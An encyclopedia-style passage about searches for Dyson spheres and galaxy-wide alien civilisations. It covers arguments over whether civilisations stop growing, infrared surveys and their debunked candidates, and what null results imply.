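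A population that is stable overall can contain a group that is still growing. Mullan and Haqq-Misra write that "renegade" subpopulations with slightly higher birth rates can invalidate a forecast within a few generations. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that grows by two percent a year while everyone else declines by half a percent. The group would be a majority after 276 years if its children kept its habits. Energy use could also grow without any more people if machines built more machines, as in Binder's model. Falling birth rates are therefore evidence against Malthusian pressure as a general law, but they do not show that growth will end.

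### Reasons a civilisation might stop

In 2009, Haqq-Misra and Baum proposed a "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large, old galaxy. They argued that exponential growth cannot last, so civilisations either grow slowly and survive or grow fast and collapse. On this view, our failure to see anyone rules out only civilisations that keep growing exponentially. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find this compelling because they calculate that waste heat would force a growing civilisation to change course within a few centuries.

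Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations*, questioned the assumption that more energy means more progress. They classed civilisations by how they relate to their environment. The simplest use it as they find it. More advanced ones alter it, then alter themselves to suit it, and finally merge with it. A civilisation could advance through all these stages without using more energy, and would become harder to detect as it did so.

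In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) based their argument on research about cities. When a city doubles in size, its output more than doubles, and growth of this sort would reach infinity in a finite time, as von Foerster's curve does. Cities avoid a crisis by innovating, but the innovations have to come faster and faster. Wong and Bartlett proposed that a civilisation joined into one global city would eventually be unable to innovate fast enough. It would then collapse, unless it had foreseen the problem and chosen stability over growth.

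The population record fits part of this. World population left its runaway growth curve without a collapse or a plan, so a civilisation may have easier ways to end runaway growth than Wong and Bartlett's choice suggests. But none of the three arguments gives a reason why every civilisation would have to stop growing.

### Why a few could be enough

The American astrophysicist Michael Hart made the main reply in 1975. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) extended it from travel to energy use. Hart considered explanations such as a lack of interest in space travel. These might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in one year, but to explain an empty galaxy they must hold for every species, for every culture within it, and for as long as each one lasts. Wright and colleagues use the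 term "monocultural fallacy" for applying to all cultures something that could be true of one.

This is a selection argument. Civilisations that expand will end up holding most of the territory and be the easiest to see, whether or not expansion is common. If each civilisation has an independent one percent chance of expanding, the chance that none does is about 90 percent for ten civilisations and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand.

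The argument also needs enough time for an expanding civilisation to spread. Wright and colleagues estimated the longest it could reasonably take by assuming poor technology that never improves:

- Ships travel at a ten-thousandth of light speed, about as fast as our own interplanetary probes.
- Each settled system launches one ship every 10,000 years.
- No ship can go further than about 33 light years.

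At this speed a journey to a nearby star takes up to about 100,000 years. The stars move in that time, so each settled system gains new neighbours. Wright and colleagues compare the process to the mixing of a gas, and estimate that settlement would fill the Galaxy in 100 million to a billion years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, also stress that a single expanding civilisation is enough to fill the Galaxy. One that travelled continuously at a tenth of light speed could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

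This version does not depend on population pressure. Wright and colleagues point out that a ship could never carry enough people to relieve overcrowding, and that Europeans founded colonies for many other reasons. A society with a stable population could still launch one ship every 10,000 years, and such societies might spread better because they last longer.

### Where the selection argument is weak

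The chance that nobody expands is tiny only if the civilisations' fates are independent. If they all face the same obstacle, having more of them does not make it more likely that one will expand. Some astronomers have suggested that gamma-ray bursts, which are explosions linked to the deaths of massive stars, sterilised large parts of the Galaxy until fairly recently. Every civilisation would then be young, and none would have had time to spread.

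Expansion also dies out if each colony founds, on average, fewer than one lasting colony in its lifetime. With a launch every 10,000 years and one success in ten, a colony would have to last 100,000 years to replace itself. Wright and colleagues state a similar condition, but nobody knows how long colonies would last or how often ships would succeed. In other researchers' models, colonies that have lost interest in expanding can hem in those that have not, leaving large regions empty. Wright and colleagues reply that the stars' motion would soon break up any such barrier.

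The argument for expansion does not apply to a single coordinated civilisation that can stop all its members from expanding. Wright and colleagues think such coordination is impossible between stars, because messages would take years or centuries and distant colonies would develop their own cultures. The same reasoning implies that coordination is possible around one star, where a message takes hours. A civilisation that had never left its home star could decide to stay there and enforce that decision. Even distant colonies might remain alike if the settlers were machines that copied their instructions without error.

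The least secure step in the argument is from settling a galaxy to using its energy. A galaxy full of civilisations like ours would use less power in total than the Sun gives off. Selection favours groups that send out ships, which they can do without surrounding their stars. Surrounding a star is also much harder. By one comparison from 2015, our most distant probes fell short of the nearest star by a factor of a few thousand, while our solar panels fell short of covering the Sun by a factor of 10^17.

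Wright and colleagues address this step by defining intelligent life as life that can use energy to overcome local shortages, as people do when they desalinate seawater. They argue that energy is the only remaining limit on such life, so it can keep growing until it has used all the available energy. They acknowledge that other forms of intelligence may exist and that a search for waste heat would miss them. The definition identifies what a search could find, but it is not evidence that such civilisations are common.

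Rivalry could push a civilisation to the Dyson limit, since groups sharing a star might each add collectors to capture light before the others did. But these groups would live within a few light hours of each other, so they would be best placed to agree on a limit. The selection argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect settled galaxies than to expect civilisations at the Dyson limit.

### What a search can see

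Collectors dim a star's visible light only slightly unless they cover most of it, but they can make it far brighter in the infrared. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, worked out by how much. If collectors catch a share α of the light from a star with surface temperature Ts and give it off as heat at temperature T, the star's brightness at long infrared wavelengths changes by a factor of

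1 − α + α × (Ts/T)³

For a star at 4,000 K and collectors at 255 K that catch 15 percent of the light, the factor is about 580. The formula overstates the effect at the shorter wavelengths astronomers have surveyed, but at 22 microns the star would still look about 135 times brighter. Its visible light would fall by only 15 percent.

The main difficulty is therefore dust rather than brightness. Dust is abundant, and around a star or in a galaxy it also absorbs starlight and emits it in the infrared.

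### Searches among the stars

Fermilab physicist Richard Carrigan published the first whole-sky limit on Dyson spheres in 2009, using data from the infrared satellite IRAS. He compared the spectra of about 11,000 objects with the smooth glow expected from a sphere at 100 to 600 K. The data could have revealed a complete sphere around a Sun-like star within about 1,000 light years, a region with roughly a million such stars. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) summarises the result. Most of the best matches were ordinary dusty objects such as old giant stars, and only a few weak candidates remained. One had a nearly featureless glow at 376 K, but Carrigan thought it was probably a distant red giant. Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura searched 545 stars within about 80 light years and found no nearly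 complete sphere.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looked for partial Dyson spheres. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (*Project Hephaistos*, 2024) combined data from three surveys on about five million stars within 1,000 light years. The surveys were Gaia in visible light, 2MASS in the near infrared, and WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky at wavelengths up to 22 microns. They looked for stars that were normal up to about 5 microns but too bright at 12 and 22 microns. After they rejected those with obvious natural explanations, seven remained, all red dwarfs.

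| Candidate | Distance (light years) | Temperature of the supposed sphere | Share of starlight caught | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 138 K | 8% | Radio source at the same position, which suggests a background galaxy |
| B | 690 | 275 K | 7% | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| C | 716 | 187 K | 14% | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| D | 690 | 178 K | 16% | Background galaxy confirmed |
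| E | 896 | 180 K | 8% | Background galaxy confirmed |
| F | 864 | 176 K | 17% | No clear sign of a background galaxy |
| G | 815 | 100 K | 13% | Background galaxy confirmed |

None of these stars would have hosted a Type II civilisation, measured by the power collected. Star D, for example, has at most three percent of the Sun's luminosity. Its collectors would have caught only part of that, no more than about 2 × 10^24 W, which corresponds to a K value of 1.83.

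One natural explanation was that the stars were young and still had discs of dust around them. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Project Hephaistos* for the seven stars and three similar ones, labelled H, I and J. All ten had the size and surface gravity of mature red dwarfs. Young stars that are drawing in gas glow strongly at one wavelength of hydrogen. The team took spectra of five of the stars. Four showed no such glow, and the fifth showed a weak one that ordinary magnetic activity could explain. This ruled out young discs, but the heat could still have come from something else in the same direction.

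WISE could easily blend two such sources, because it blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 microns and less than about 12 arcseconds apart at 22 microns. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) A galaxy hidden by dust can be almost invisible in ordinary light and very bright at the wavelengths where the seven stars stood out.

Tongtian Ren and colleagues found the first evidence in 2024, when they reported radio sources near A, B and G. These were suspicious because red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves. Sharper observations showed that the source near G was the core of a distant galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and that the long-wave infrared light came from that galaxy.

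In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (July 2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues checked the others using existing images. After correcting for each star's movement across the sky, they measured whether the infrared glow was centred on the star. B's glow was centred about 3 arcseconds from the star, together with the radio source. Near C, they found a faint object, probably a galaxy, 3.5 arcseconds from the star but only 0.4 arcseconds from the centre of the 12-micron glow. D, E and F showed no obvious contamination.

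The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper infrared images, observed D and E in 2025. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 microns, the star supplied only about 2 percent of the light in D and 10 percent in E. At D's distance, one arcsecond is about 200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is too far out for a sphere at 180 K, which would have to be closer to its star than the Earth is to the Sun. The spectra also show that the galaxies are billions of light years away.

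F is therefore still open, but the lack of an obvious galaxy near it means little. The same method missed the galaxies near D and E because they lie so close to the line of sight. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dust-hidden galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

They also explained why the 2024 paper had underestimated this risk. Suazo and colleagues had calculated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds by chance. They expected two or three cases because they applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding its light, so they were not a fair sample. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. This is an overestimate, because other checks would have caught most of them, but it shows that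 seven chance alignments were not very unlikely. Any project that picks the oddest few stars out of millions should expect a similar problem.

### Searches among the galaxies

Hart's argument gave Wright and colleagues a reason to look beyond the Milky Way. It implies that a galaxy is either empty of spacefaring species or full of them. Ours might have to be empty for us to be here, since settlers would probably have taken over the Earth long ago, but other galaxies could be full. If Hart was wrong, and many civilisations surround their stars without spreading, the Milky Way is the better place to look.

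Griffith and colleagues searched the roughly 100,000 galaxies that appear as more than points to WISE. They began with about 200,000 extended objects, removed artefacts, dust clouds and stars with automatic filters and by eye, and studied the 563 reddest. No galaxy was giving off more than 85 percent of its starlight as heat at the temperatures expected of a civilisation, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the share to exceed 50 percent. These include Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust heated by new stars, so the number with civilisations could well be zero.

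Later searches have tried to detect smaller shares. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, review two of them:

- In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for galaxies enclosed so completely that they glowed just above the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. He found none among about three million, but the search would have missed partly enclosed or warmer ones.
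- In 2026 Huang and colleagues capped the waste heat of about 20,000 galaxies at 1.7 to 2.9 percent of starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that these are not measurements of individual galaxies, because the method compares a typical heat output with the Milky Way's luminosity. It also excludes the galaxies that are brightest in the infrared, which could include a real host.

Curtis and colleagues modelled each galaxy in detail instead. They used brightness measurements of 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared. A galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light indicates how many stars it has and how much of their light is absorbed by dust, and therefore how much heat the dust should give off. Collectors would dim the stars and add heat beyond that amount.

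To test the method, they added artificial swarms to each galaxy's data, at 11 levels from 0 to 50 percent of its starlight. In galaxies that form few new stars, and so have little dust, the method could detect swarms that used as little as four or five percent of the starlight. None of the 129 real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. For the quiet galaxies without a bright central black hole, the typical upper limit was below 0.3 percent. In a galaxy like ours, 0.3 percent of the starlight would be about 4 × 10^34 W, the output of a hundred million Suns.

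A newer search of 129 galaxies detected no swarms, which implies with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies host swarms using a quarter of the starlight. Even a perfect method could only lower that limit to 2.3 percent with a sample this size. Griffith and colleagues' search is better evidence of how rare very large civilisations are, but the newer search is better evidence of how much energy a civilisation in a particular galaxy could be using.

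### What finding nothing counts against

The number of swarms that astronomers could see at any one time is

N = b × f × L

where b is how many industrial species arise per year in the region searched, f is the share of them that reach the Dyson limit, and L is how long a swarm lasts on average. A search that finds nothing limits only the product. It cannot tell a galaxy in which many species arise and none builds a swarm from one in which we are the only species.

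It therefore counts against the combined claim that industrial species are common and that most long-lived ones reach the Dyson limit and stay there. Dyson's premise can still hold if such species are extremely rare, but if they are common, most long-lived ones either don't reach the limit or don't stay there. If every civilisation's energy use grew linearly, as in Gurovich's fit to ours, none would have reached the limit yet.

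The number of swarms that could ever have existed depends strongly on their lifetime, L. If none of Carrigan's million stars has a complete sphere, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about three Sun-like stars in a million do. A galaxy with ten billion such stars could therefore contain up to about 30,000 spheres. If each lasted five billion years, at most about 60,000 could have arisen over the Galaxy's ten-billion-year history. If each lasted only a million years, the number could be 300 million. Swarms may well be short-lived, since their collectors begin to collide soon after anyone stops steering them. Many civilisations could then have reached the limit without leaving a swarm for us to see.

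The evidence from whole galaxies is harder to explain away, because Wright and colleagues expect a spacefaring species to fill its galaxy in a small part of the galaxy's life. They estimate that only about one percent of galaxies with such a species would be seen while partly settled. Among 100,000 galaxies, none was found with a civilisation using more than 85 percent of the starlight, which means that fewer than about 1 in 30,000 galaxies has such a civilisation. Either spacefaring species are that rare, or they almost never use most of their galaxy's light. Short lifetimes are a weaker explanation for whole galaxies, because the failure of one colony would not end a civilisation spread across a galaxy.

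A galactic civilisation could escape notice in other ways. Lacki pointed out in 2019 that a few bright stars give off most of a galaxy's light. A civilisation might prefer red dwarfs, which are far more numerous and last much longer. It could then enclose most of the stars in its galaxy and still capture only a small part of the light. Searches that used WISE would also miss collectors much colder than 100 K.

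None of this shows whether a civilisation could exceed the Dyson limit. We would see an empty sky if no civilisation could pass the limit, if many could but none had tried, or if there were no other civilisations. Civilisations above the limit would also be hard to detect because their fuel might not last long. By converting 40 percent of Jupiter's mass into energy, a civilisation could match the Sun's output for about five billion years, but at a thousand times that output the supply would last less than six million years, or under a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Only a detection could help settle the question, such as an object giving off far more heat than any star inside it could supply.

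Broken swarms might leave evidence that outlasts their heat, because starlight would blow some of their dust into interstellar space. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* that tough grains about 0.6 microns across could travel thousands of light years, and that a few could land on the Moon intact. The lunar surface has been collecting dust for about four billion years, so a search there could find evidence of civilisations that died out long ago.

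If a search of a cubic metre of lunar soil found no artificial grains, they estimate, it would rule out Sun-like stars having typically shed more than a tenth of an Earth mass of artificial dust. The search would be a strong test for Dyson's original thick shell but a poor one for thin collectors. Dyson's shell would be made from the mass of Jupiter, which is 318 times that of the Earth, so if all of a shell became dust and escaped, one shell for every 3,000 stars would be enough to reach the threshold. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, made from half of Mercury, has less than three percent of the Earth's mass, so every Sun-like star could have had one without the search finding a grain. Nobody has yet carried out the search.
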